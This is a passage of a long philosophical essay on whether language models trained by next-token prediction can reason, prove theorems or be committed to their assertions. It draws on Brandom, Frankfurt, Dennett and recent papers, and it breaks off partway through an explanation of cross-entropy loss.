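# Next-token prediction and commitment to truth: whether language models can only simulate reasoning and proof

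## The claim, and how language models are trained

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Language models run ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other conversational AI systems, and people now ask them for legal arguments, medical explanations and mathematical proofs. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether these models reason or only imitate reasoning. On one view, a system whose basic training consists of predicting text can produce text that looks like reasoning, but neither truth nor logic constrains what it writes. Some opponents reply that predicting text well already requires keeping track of what is true. Others point out that developers now train models further and reward correct answers. Still others hold that a system is reasoning if its behaviour follows the right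 pattern.

Mathematical proof is a good place to examine the dispute because in mathematics it is unusually clear whether an argument works or only resembles one that does. Both texts below are attempts to prove that a number is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it.

> Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor. Then p² = 2q², so 2 divides p², and hence 2 divides p. Write p = 2k. Then 4k² = 2q², so q² = 2k², and 2 divides q as well. But p and q have no common factor. So √2 is irrational.

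> Suppose √8 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor. Then p² = 8q², so 8 divides p², and hence 8 divides p. Write p = 8k. Then 64k² = 8q², so q² = 8k², and 8 divides q as well. But p and q have no common factor. So √8 is irrational.

The √2 text is a valid proof, but the √8 text is not, although its conclusion is true. The error is the step "hence 8 divides p". If a prime number such as 2 divides a square, it also divides the number that was squared. This does not hold for 8, which is not prime and divides 4², which is 16, but not 4. The same argument with 4 in place of 8 would "prove" that √4 is irrational, when √4 is 2. A small change repairs the proof, because p² = 8q² does imply that 4 divides p, which is enough to reach a contradiction.

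A language model could write either text. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg (2025) recall that early models consistently gave the classic proof that √2 is irrational, but often failed or became incoherent when asked to prove the same of √3, √8 or √23, which each need a little more mathematics. Newer models do much better. Still, the faulty text is fluent and correctly laid out, and each of its sentences closely resembles sentences in textbooks. Whether anything in a language model favours the valid text over the faulty one depends first on how developers make the model.

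### Prediction, sampling and the stages of training

Software first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. The model is a neural network, a large calculation whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, it computes P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. This task is called next-token prediction. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be".

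The system writes by picking one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the calculation again on the longer text. It can pick the most probable token every time, but more often it draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "so 8 divides p², and hence" a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the token "8" and 0.2 to the token "4". If the system draws in proportion to those probabilities, about seven runs in ten will continue with the faulty step and two in ten with the sound one. The draw doesn't take validity into account, so validity can affect the result only through whatever shaped the probabilities.

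Pretraining is the first stage in setting the weights, which start out random and so produce random predictions. Developers run the network over text from websites, books, articles and program code, often trillions of words in total. After each prediction, a formula called the loss function measures how far off it was, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next in the text more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner note, cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Every prediction in pretraining is judged against the token the author wrote, even where the author was wrong. If the text contains a faulty step in the proof for √8, the faulty step counts as the right prediction at that point.

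Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller, selected set of prompts with good responses, from which it learns the form of a helpful reply. They also have people rank several responses to the same prompt, and train the model further to make responses like the favoured ones more probable. Developers want these rankings to reflect helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A person's judgement of truth can affect the weights through these rankings, but only as far as that person can judge, so a rater who misses the slip about 8 may well favour a response that contains it.

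Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model produces an attempt, the attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from human rankings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or whether a numerical answer matches the known one. A score from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The term doesn't imply anything about whether the steps caused the answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* explains that progress has been steady in coding and mathematics because whether code runs or a proof is correct has a definite answer, which can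 serve as a training signal. What the check covers matters a great deal, since the faulty text would pass a check of only its verdict, "√8 is irrational", but fail a check of every line.

### What counts as a proof

About a hundred years ago, the mathematician David Hilbert gave an exact definition of proof. As Nesterov (2026) presents it in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, a proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ is either an axiom, agreed in advance, or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ" (if Aⱼ, then Aᵢ). A statement is provable if it is the last line of some such sequence. Checking a proof takes patience but no insight, so a computer can do it. Proof assistants such as Lean check formal proofs in a similar way, line by line against fixed rules.

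Hilbert's definition of a proof doesn't mention an author. If someone chose symbols by tossing coins and the result satisfied the conditions, it would be a proof. Tanswell and Berg use a similar case for another purpose. In their example, a random number generator might output 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, which fits the rule "add 2" even though the generator isn't following that rule. By Hilbert's standard, a language model can certainly produce proofs, because only the sequence matters.

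Mathematicians do not publish proofs of that kind. Nesterov knows of nobody who has ever tried to submit an article in strict Hilbert form, and calls the idea that mathematics deals in completely objective truth "a convenient lie". Journals print informal proofs, written in prose for readers who can fill in the gaps. Even the short proof that √2 is irrational assumes that every fraction has a lowest form and that a prime dividing a square divides its root. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposes that an expert should become convinced of a proof's conclusion just by considering the steps. This standard can be hard to meet. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, and according to Tanswell and Berg even the mathematicians involved believe that it contains many errors. They accept it because they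 expect experts could correct each error without substantial new mathematics.

High reliability does not turn evidence into a proof in this sense either. The Miller–Rabin test can establish that a huge number is prime with as small a chance of error as one likes, but mathematicians still do not treat a passed test as a proof. Some philosophers think the difference lies in the activity behind the text. Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, whose view Tanswell and Berg discuss, compare a written proof to a travel diary because it reports how someone set out to establish a theorem, made a plan and carried it out. On that account, a text with no such activity behind it describes work that nobody did, even if every step in it is correct.

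### The claim as its defenders put it

The phrase most people know, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper is mainly about the environmental harm and financial cost of ever larger models, and the biases in bodies of text too large for anyone to know well. The phrase comes from a passage that describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", using information about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part. The passage was about GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and was written before ChatGPT and well before reasoning models.

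Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has held to her position since. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object even to saying that such a system makes mistakes, because the word "mistake" suggests someone was trying to get it right. In an interview, El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she attributes the illusion to how people understand language. She says they imagine a mind behind a text because human speakers have one, but that in this case the mind does not exist.

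Philosophers have since developed the claim. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) conclude from the training and sampling described above that models are trained to capture the distribution of tokens in text, "not to evaluate truth". In an example they borrow from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon is in effect asking which words are most likely to follow that question. The model answers "Neil Armstrong" because the training texts so often continue that way. They add that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. They also use an old distinction in the philosophy of science between coming up with a hypothesis and testing it. In their view, models only come up with hypotheses, unless developers attach other systems to test them.

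Tanswell and Berg apply the charge to mathematics, calling false but plausible output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. They are sympathetic to the argument that models only imitate mathematics, because no plan lies behind a phrase like "we need to show", but they worry that this argument keeps changing the standard so that no machine could ever meet it. They conclude that proofs from language models can never supply properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha argues that current models have no internal representation of propositions, the things that are true or false, and that truth therefore cannot constrain what they generate.

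### Three claims under one name

These writers do not all make the same claim. The researcher David Manheim has complained that people repeat "stochastic parrot" without specifying an argument. Singal reports in *Here’s An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid* that Manheim wrote a paper to separate the possible arguments and judge which are valid. It helps to distinguish three claims about reasoning and proof.

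The training claim is that the objective, next-token prediction, rewards matching text rather than stating truths or making valid inferences. Assessing this claim means examining the training procedure to work out what it favours.

The performance claim is that language models cannot reason or construct proofs reliably because of their training. Evidence about this claim comes from tests on unfamiliar problems and studies of the computations inside a network.

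The standing claim is that a language model is not committed to what it says, however good its output. Someone committed to a claim must accept what follows from it and, if challenged, defend or withdraw it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, says that models generate candidate moves in a conversation and human beings determine what standing those moves have. The claim rests on the difference between a regularity, which is what usually happens, and a norm, which is a standard by which an act is correct or incorrect. A model that wrote valid steps 9,999 times in 10,000 would show a regularity, but defenders of the standing claim hold that no such score could make the remaining step the model's own error, which it would have to withdraw.

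These claims are easy to confuse. Floridi and colleagues discuss the well-known finding that adding "let's think step by step" to a question leads a model to write out intermediate steps and improves its accuracy on multi-step problems. They say the model is still not performing real deduction, because the prompt triggers output that mimics the way people lay out their steps, and such steps accompany correct solutions in the training data. The premise about the training data is plausible enough, but the conclusion about the trained model could mean two things. It may mean that the network applies no rule that holds regardless of subject matter. That would support the performance claim, but only an examination of the network and its behaviour could establish it. Or it may mean that the model does not take its premises to justify its conclusion, which the philosopher Paul Boghossian requires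 of any inference. That is much closer to the standing claim, and the improvement in accuracy is hardly evidence against it.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that because developers pretrain models to predict tokens, the models only predict tokens and so cannot reason. They find that this argument ignores the later stages of training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. It is just as tempting to infer too much from what a model can do. A correct solution to a hard problem counts against the performance claim, but it does not show whether the model takes responsibility for the solution.

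Few people reject the training claim as an account of pretraining. Millière and Buckner grant that next-token prediction does not seem like an objective that would give a network's internal states the function of representing the world. Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. Some think that prediction at scale produces an implicit model of the world, so that training indirectly rewards truth. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière have argued that training on human preferences can supply what pretraining lacks, because it selects for factual accuracy.

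The strong form of the performance claim has lost ground. In 2023 Konstantine Arkoudas concluded from a series of logic puzzles that GPT-4 could not reason. By mid-2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI had solved a famous open problem in geometry, and Quanta Magazine reported that nobody denies such models can produce significant and accurate results. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University accept that the models work, but doubt that the steps the models write out explain how they reach their answers. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses the best-known negative results, from researchers at Apple, as the product of a quirk in obsolete models.

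Opinion divides differently on the standing claim, since one can admire a model's mathematics and still accept it. Bender accepts the claim, as does *Asymmetric Communication*. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that present-day models cannot regulate what they assert in the way truth requires. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) names Patrick Butlin, Emanuel Viebahn and Reto Gubelmann as sceptics about machine assertion but leaves the question open, adding that some outputs may work as assertions by proxy when a person authorises or adopts them. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever disagree with the claim. They note that people say, literally and consistently, that models answer their questions, and they take this as good initial reason to think that models do answer and have the beliefs and intentions behind answering. *Stress-Testing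 the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) starts from the idea that a rational agent who asserts something becomes accountable for what others can infer from it, and uses that idea to define a quantity that can be measured in a model's answers.

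## What it takes to be committed to a claim

Philosophers disagree about what it is to assert something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion sorts their theories into descriptive and normative ones. On a typical descriptive theory, to assert something is to express a belief. Normative theories hold that assertion depends essentially on norms, for instance on what the speaker becomes answerable for. The choice of theory affects what defenders of the standing claim, that a language model is not committed to what it outputs, have to show. If asserting is expressing a belief, they need to show that models have no beliefs, but if it is making oneself answerable, a model could have something very like beliefs and still assert nothing. The fullest defences of the standing claim take the normative view and draw on the American philosopher Robert Brandom.

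### Keeping score

In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, a chapter of *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. Each player has a score, which lists the claims that count as theirs. Someone who asserts "The swatch is red" puts that sentence on their score and ought to add "The swatch is coloured". Even if they miss this consequence, as people often do, they are still bound by it, and Brandom calls this being committed to a claim.

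The score also shows which commitments a speaker is entitled to, meaning those they have good enough reasons for. Someone who guesses the colour is as committed as someone who looked, but only the one who looked is entitled. A speaker who asserts something accepts that others may ask for their reasons. Brandom calls two claims incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "The swatch is red" and "The swatch is green". A speaker who asserts both is committed to both but loses any entitlement to them.

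Suppose a chatbot outputs "7 divides 91" and, a few turns later, "91 is prime". The table gives the score a listener would keep for a person who wrote the same words.

| Output | What the speaker is committed to | What the speaker is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| "7 divides 91." | 7 divides 91; 91 has a divisor other than 1 and itself; 91 is not prime | "7 divides 91" and its consequences, given a reason such as 7 × 13 = 91 |
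| "91 is prime." | Everything above, and also: 91 is prime; 7 does not divide 91 | Neither "7 divides 91" nor "91 is prime", as long as both stand |
| "I take back that 91 is prime, because 7 × 13 = 91." | 7 divides 91; 91 is not prime | Both, because of the multiplication |

After the first turn, a listener may put "91 is not prime" on the speaker's score even if nobody has said it, because it follows from what the speaker said. Everyone in a conversation keeps such a score for themselves and for others, and the versions can differ. After the second turn, the speaker must withdraw one of the claims or show that the two don't conflict, even if nobody has noticed the clash. Multiplying 7 by 13 shows which claim to withdraw. The speaker must also correct anything they based on that claim. For example, if they had told someone that 91 chairs can't be arranged in several equal rows, they would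 have to correct that with that person too.

Current chatbots readily produce replies like the one in the last row. Defenders of the standing claim don't dispute this, but they reject the idea that the chatbot was ever obliged to make the repair.

Brandom also separates two ways in which an assertion can be correct. The speaker may have followed all the rules, checked the evidence and reasoned well, or the claim may be true. Someone who trusts a misprinted table of primes could blamelessly claim that 91 is prime, and the claim would still be false. On his account, "91 is prime" differs in content from "I am entitled to claim that 91 is prime" because different claims are incompatible with each. "I do not exist" is incompatible with the claim about my entitlement but not with the claim that 91 is prime. So although commitments and entitlements come from how people treat one another, what people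 commit themselves to can be a matter of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. For the dispute about language models, this means that the falsity of an output doesn't show that the model violated a norm, just as a misprint doesn't show that the table violated one.

Two decades before the term "stochastic parrots" appeared, Brandom held that a parrot that says "The swatch is red" perfectly has claimed nothing, because it has no idea what it would be committing itself to. For Brandom (2018), understanding an utterance means knowing what the speaker is committed to, what would entitle them to it and what is incompatible with it. A language model is much less like the parrot in this respect, since it can usually list what follows from a sentence and what conflicts with it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) proposes Brandom's theory of meaning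 as a foundation for understanding these models.

The proposal is most plausible in mathematics. Brandom thinks that relations between sentences can't by themselves fix the meaning of most words, since using "red" correctly also involves looking at things, but he allows that they might do so for some abstract mathematical concepts. A system that has only processed text might therefore use "prime" with its full meaning. This wouldn't show that the system is committed to what it says, since an actor playing a mathematician may know exactly what follows from her lines without being committed to any of them.

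### Following a rule and conforming to one

The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" uses Brandom's account to argue that language models neither understand nor assert anything. Sambrotta (2026) sets out and extends the argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. On this view, words get their meaning from a practice in which people treat one another as committed and entitled, and correct one another accordingly. Understanding a language means taking part in that practice, which requires following its norms of inference. Language models only conform to those norms, however closely, so what they produce is a simulation of assertion.

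The argument depends on the difference between following a rule and conforming to one. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it follows a rule. If another driver's engine happens to stall at every red light, that driver conforms to the rule without following it. The random number generator that outputs 2, 4, 6, 8 likewise conforms to a rule without following it.

A finite run of behaviour fits many different rules, as Saul Kripke showed with "quus", an invented operation that agrees with addition up to a point. This is a problem for what Brandom calls "regularism", the view that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way. Suppose a model answers every question about divisibility correctly up to 10,000 and then starts giving wrong answers. It may have broken the rule for divisibility, or it may have conformed to another rule that diverges there. Its behaviour alone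 doesn't decide which, and its answers count as mistakes only if there is a rule it was supposed to follow.

One might suppose instead that a reasoner follows a rule by consulting it. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that a written rule has to be interpreted, and that a rule for interpreting it would need interpreting in turn. Lewis Carroll had found a similar regress in logic. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), Achilles tries to make the Tortoise accept a conclusion about a triangle. The story works equally well with 91:

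- (A) A number with a divisor other than 1 and itself is not prime.
- (B) 91 has such a divisor, namely 7.
- (Z) 91 is not prime.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why it must accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, C: if A and B are true, then Z is true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, because it would first need to accept another premise, D: if A, B and C are true, then Z is true. Months later, Achilles has written more than a thousand premises in his notebook, and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z. Adding a rule of inference to the premises isn't the same as applying it, so at some point the reasoner has to infer Z from A and B.

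Telling a model to apply the rules of logic adds text to its prompt, as Achilles added C to the notebook. Whether the model then reasons logically depends on what the network does with that text. But the same is true of a student who copies a rule from the blackboard, and Carroll's story gives no reason to think that only a person can go from having a rule to applying it. In Hilbert's definition of proof, the rule that permits Aᵢ after Aⱼ and "Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ" is not itself a line of the proof. A proof assistant applies that rule because its program carries out the step. The regress shows that inference has to be something a system does, and a machine may well do it.

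Brandom avoids both regularism and the regress by locating norms in a shared practice, in which people treat some moves as correct and others as incorrect, mostly without stating any rule. Sambrotta uses this account to contrast how children and models learn. Adults who correct a child treat the child as having made a claim and as answerable for it. Training adjusts a model to reproduce statistical regularities, and Sambrotta holds that this remains true when people rate its answers. On this view, a model responds to norms of a sort, but only to norms about which tokens go together, and no amount of such training would enable it to understand what follows from what.

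Sambrotta has good reason to say that developers don't treat a model in training as someone who has made a claim. Sambrotta also says that models have learned only which words go together, which is a claim about the inside of a network. Sambrotta supports it by describing how training works and reports no experiments. A description of training can't show whether the claim is true, for the reason Millière and Buckner gave when they named the redescription fallacy.

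Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, grants the models more, calling them norm-sensitive because they keep track of norms and adjust when someone points out a violation. For example, if a user objects that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, the chatbot apologises and uses "Canberra" for the rest of the conversation. But he thinks the models are not norm-responsible, which would require them to recognise a claim as their own and themselves as bound by it. He points out that the same error may come back in a new conversation. Nor does he think that a written chain of thought makes a system norm-responsible. The system would have to identify the earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint on later outputs, and take responsibility for removing contradictions between conversations. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, likewise found that Claude Sonnet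 could discuss revising an answer but did not "cleanly own withdrawals".

The argument from new conversations works only if a speaker must be self-aware to be bound by a claim, and critics of the standing claim will ask Leighton to defend that premise. Someone with severe amnesia who promises to return a book and forgets the promise has still promised. On Brandom's account, speakers are bound by whatever others may rightly hold them to, even if they don't remember or acknowledge it. Leighton's examples do show that models don't reliably keep track of their own commitments, but it doesn't follow from this alone that they have no commitments.

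### What a chatbot's answer might be

Even if the chatbot asserts nothing when it outputs "91 is prime", people learn things from such outputs, complain about them and act on them. Philosophers have proposed several explanations.

In "Artificial Speech and Its Authors" (2013), Philip Nickel looks for the responsible speaker among the people behind the machine. On this kind of view, a chatbot's answer is an assertion by proxy that commits those people, much as a press officer's statement commits the company. Courts can apply this kind of view. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its website chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

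The idea fits less well when a student asks a general-purpose chatbot about 91. No one at the company considered or authorised the sentence, so Sambrotta thinks that ordinary exchanges lack an identifiable person on whose behalf the system could speak. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, adds that speech creates commitments between particular speakers. If a friend misleads me, my complaint is against that friend, and compensation from the friend's employer wouldn't resolve it. Löhr concludes that responsibility for a chatbot's output seems to belong to the chatbot itself. So either chatbots don't speak at all, or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

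Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find good reasons to think that chatbots assert things and weighty objections to the idea. They therefore regard chatbots as proto-assertors, which occupy an intermediate position like that of a child learning to talk. A two-year-old who says "doggy" is doing more than making a noise, but nobody would hold the child to everything that follows from calling something a dog. Sambrotta replies that a young child has begun to grasp the norms of inference, while a model responds to norms of a different kind. Settling this disagreement requires evidence about models, and experiments could detect whether they are partly sensitive to what follows from what. The comparison with children is also limited, because adults treat children as speakers partly because they expect them to grow into full responsibility, and that expectation may have no counterpart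 for a chatbot.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe that users play. He builds on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which objects used as props determine what is true in a game. People often play such games to convey real facts about the prop. Someone who says that Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot, and a listener learns where the town is. A user who pretends that a chatbot has claimed something can likewise learn from it if the chatbot is reliable. Mallory compares chatbots with scientific instruments.

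Mallory's view explains how people can learn from a chatbot without treating it as committed to what it says. The claim that the chatbot's output is "literally meaningless" is harder to accept, particularly for mathematics. Leighton observes that maps, diagrams and mathematical expressions carry content although they have no minds, because people use them in practices where they can check and correct them. The line "7 × 13 = 91" seems to have the same truth conditions whether a teacher or a chatbot wrote it. One can reject the claim of meaninglessness and keep the rest of Mallory's view, on which people are pretending about the speaker and not about the arithmetic.

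In "AI Assertion", Butlin and Viebahn (2025) name two requirements for a machine to make real assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They hold that a base model lacks the descriptive function, since it only continues text. Models fine-tuned for correctness may have it, but Butlin and Viebahn think these models can't be sanctioned in the relevant way. A later system might meet both conditions, but Sambrotta considers them insufficient unless the system also genuinely responds to norms of inference. Sambrotta prefers to call chatbot outputs "degenerate speech acts", which keep the form of assertion while no agent takes on the commitment.

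### Bullshit, belief and caring about being right

Other arguments start from a speaker's attitude to the truth. In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, object to calling false output "hallucination" because the word suggests that the system tried to perceive something and misperceived it. They prefer Harry Frankfurt's term, "bullshit". For Frankfurt, a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter says whatever serves the purpose and doesn't care whether it is true. True statements can therefore be bullshit too. On this view, a chatbot's true statement that 7 divides 91 is bullshit just as much as its false statement that 91 is prime.

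Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They think ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends, in their view, on whether we can ascribe intentions to it. They suggest we may be able to because its designers built it to imitate a human speaker.

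Indifference, however, seems to require the capacity to care. A stone has no attitudes, so it isn't indifferent to the truth in the way a careless witness is. Defining soft bullshit as the mere absence of concern for truth would avoid this objection, but the definition would cover too much. A pocket calculator has no concern for truth either, and nobody thinks its "91" for 7 × 13 is bullshit. The obvious difference is that engineers designed the calculator to give correct results, while pretraining optimises a model to match text. If that difference matters, the charge rests on what a system's design and training select for, which is the subject of the training claim. Its force will then vary between a base model and one that developers have trained on checked answers. The label "bullshit" adds a moral tone to the training claim but gives no independent reason to accept the standing claim.

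Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a bare language model, which only continues text, has no beliefs, just as an encyclopedia contains the fact that Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon but doesn't believe it. He holds that a system with beliefs about the world must be able to revise them in light of evidence from the world, and the bare model has nothing outside its text to check its words against. He is more willing to attribute beliefs to larger systems that contain a model and can consult outside sources or interact with their surroundings. Salis and Da Pelo (2026) argue in *Chatting with LLMs* that extra kinds of input wouldn't be enough without structural changes that let a system genuinely engage with the world.

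Shanahan's argument has least force in arithmetic, because the evidence that 91 isn't prime is a calculation, which a chatbot can do if it can run a short program. It remains to be shown whether the system would correct an earlier output that conflicts with the result or explain the result away. Commitment also doesn't require belief. Someone who lies that 91 is prime is committed to the claim without believing it, which is why others can demand a retraction. A proof that models have no beliefs would therefore support the standing claim only on a theory that makes belief essential to assertion.

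Daniel Dennett held that a system believes something if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and aims reliably predicts what it does. Players predict a chess computer's moves this way, by asking what move would be best for it. Dennett rejected the assumption, common in this debate, that some further inner fact must make such a description true. On his view, saying that the chatbot believes 91 is composite should let us predict its answers to many questions. It should output that 91 chairs can stand in equal rows, that 14/91 can be simplified, and that 91 doesn't belong on a list of primes. If its answers change with the wording, the description is wrong. Whether the chatbot believes something is then an empirical question, and the answer may be a matter of degree.

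Donald Davidson also tied belief to interpretation, holding that what speakers believe and mean is what a well-informed interpreter would conclude by making the best overall sense of their words and actions. But he also held that nobody can have a belief without understanding that they might be mistaken, which helps the critics. A model that outputs "I might be mistaken" meets this condition only if it understands that it might be. Someone who relies on Dennett or Davidson to answer the standing claim must defend the premise that the best interpretation of a system's behaviour alone settles what it believes. They also need an argument from belief to commitment.

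Functionalists can try to supply that argument. They define a mental state by its role, meaning its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of. Commitment could be defined in a similar way, so that a system would be committed to "7 divides 91" if producing the sentence reliably led it to accept the consequences, reject what conflicts, give reasons on request and withdraw the claim when the reasons fail. A critic can accept all these conditions and still ask whether they make up the whole role. On Brandom's account, part of the role lies outside the speaker, in how others treat the speaker and what they may do when the speaker breaks the commitment.

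John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. In later work he argued that understanding requires a person to hold themselves to a standard. Scientists whose results contradict one another, for example, have to check the instruments, repeat the measurement and, if necessary, give up a theory they have worked on for years. Brian Cantwell Smith develops the idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he distinguishes reckoning, the calculation that computers excel at, from judgement. Judgement, in his sense, involves caring about the difference between how things seem and how they are, and deferring to the world when the two conflict.

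On Haugeland and Smith's view, a speaker who had produced both sentences about 91 would be bothered by the conflict and would go back to them without waiting for a user to complain. But a system that searched its own outputs for conflicts and corrected them might do everything that caring does, and Haugeland and Smith would have to explain what it still lacked. It also isn't clear that every commitment requires caring. A bored clerk who certifies that a sum is correct is answerable for it no matter how little he cares about it. Their point is probably defensible only as a claim about the practice as a whole, which could hardly exist if none of its members cared about being right. Sambrotta thinks models lack more than sentience, because they can't hold the normative positions that speakers hold, so his case doesn't rest on feeling.

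### Whether people could hold a model to its word

Brandom's own theory could support the critics' opponents. If commitments come from the way members of a community treat one another, then a community might start to treat a model as committed. Users could keep score of its commitments, demand reasons and refuse to rely on it after one of its claims fails. Brandom also leaves room for someone to accept that norms govern language and later explain their origin through biology or social behaviour, and such an explanation need not limit those norms to human beings.

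However, being treated as answerable can't be sufficient. Courts in medieval Europe tried pigs for killing children, but the pigs were not answerable, because they could not respond to the charge and did not hold anyone else to account. *Asymmetric Communication* therefore requires reciprocal assessment, in which a participant can face challenges and sanctions and bears the consequences when others withdraw its entitlements. A current chatbot can output a challenge to a user's claim, so reciprocity is not wholly absent. The requirement of sanctions is harder for a chatbot to meet. The linguist David Schlangen (2025) holds that a commitment must be able to have consequences when broken, though these may be as slight as other people's annoyance.

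Developers can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model that has produced false claims. Whether this sanctions the model depends on what counts as the model and whether it has anything to lose. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, distinguishes the base model, the chat-tuned model, the system with tools and memory, the combination of that system with its human users, and the finished product. The same weights may produce "7 divides 91" in one conversation and "91 is prime" in another at the same time. The speaker has contradicted itself if the speaker is the weights, but not if each conversation is a separate speaker, and in that case both speakers will be gone before anyone can hold them to their claims. A company avoids this problem because it keeps records, owns assets and employs people who respond to complaints. Anyone who thinks a community could hold a model to its word would have to argue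 that some artificial system could have a similarly stable identity and something at stake.

Gilestro mainly objects to scepticism that no evidence could change. His "mimicry trap" is the habit of conceding that a system behaves intelligently, then redescribing the behaviour as imitation to keep the original verdict. His example is animal research, where critics of crow intelligence attributed the birds' behaviour first to instinct, then to conditioning and then to specialised adaptation, as each explanation failed. He therefore challenges sceptics to say in advance what a future model would have to do for them to stop calling its behaviour mimicry. Their answer must be a test that someone could run, and they must give the same credit to a person or animal that passes it.

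*Asymmetric Communication* appears to fail this challenge openly, since it makes standing a matter of position in a practice and states that no behavioural evidence can meet such a criterion, "by design rather than by evasion". But its claim is not immune to all evidence, because it leaves open whether artificial systems could gain such a position in future. Money provides a respectable precedent. Examining the paper and ink cannot distinguish a perfect counterfeit from legal tender, because being money depends on who issued it and under what authority, but people can still find out whether a banknote is genuine by investigating something other than the note. Likewise, evidence about standing could come from institutions: who can challenge a system, who bears the consequences of its errors, and whether the system itself has a place in those arrangements.

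This defence limits what the standing claim can show. Gilestro confines his argument to intelligence, and asks critics why the property they find missing belongs to intelligence rather than to something else, such as agency or normativity. Defenders of the standing claim can answer that it belongs to normativity, but then they can't also use its absence to conclude that a model reasons badly or that its proof is likely to contain a mistake, just as one can't conclude that a banknote was badly printed because it was forged. Sambrotta's position is more vulnerable because he adds that models have acquired no sensitivity to inference, which experiments could refute. Leighton's is vulnerable for a similar reason. He describes what a norm-responsible system would do, which can be tested, but he also calls the gap conceptual and says that better training won't close it. If a later system reconciled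 its claims across conversations in the way he describes, he would have to concede the point or name the further fact about people that makes them answerable.

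## What predicting the next word rewards

According to the training claim, next-token prediction rewards matching text, whether or not the text is true or its inferences are valid. A short calculation can test much of this. Pretraining adjusts the weights only to lower the loss, so it can reward truth only where truth lowers the loss.

### The loss function and two worked cases

For a single prediction, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 1, the loss is 0. It is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses the natural logarithm. The average loss over many texts is

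L(q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x),

where p(x) is the share of texts in which x comes next, and q(x) is the probability the model gives to x. This average is the cross-entropy. It depends on what people wrote and what the model predicted, and on nothing else.

The cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text. A model that departs from them has an extra loss of

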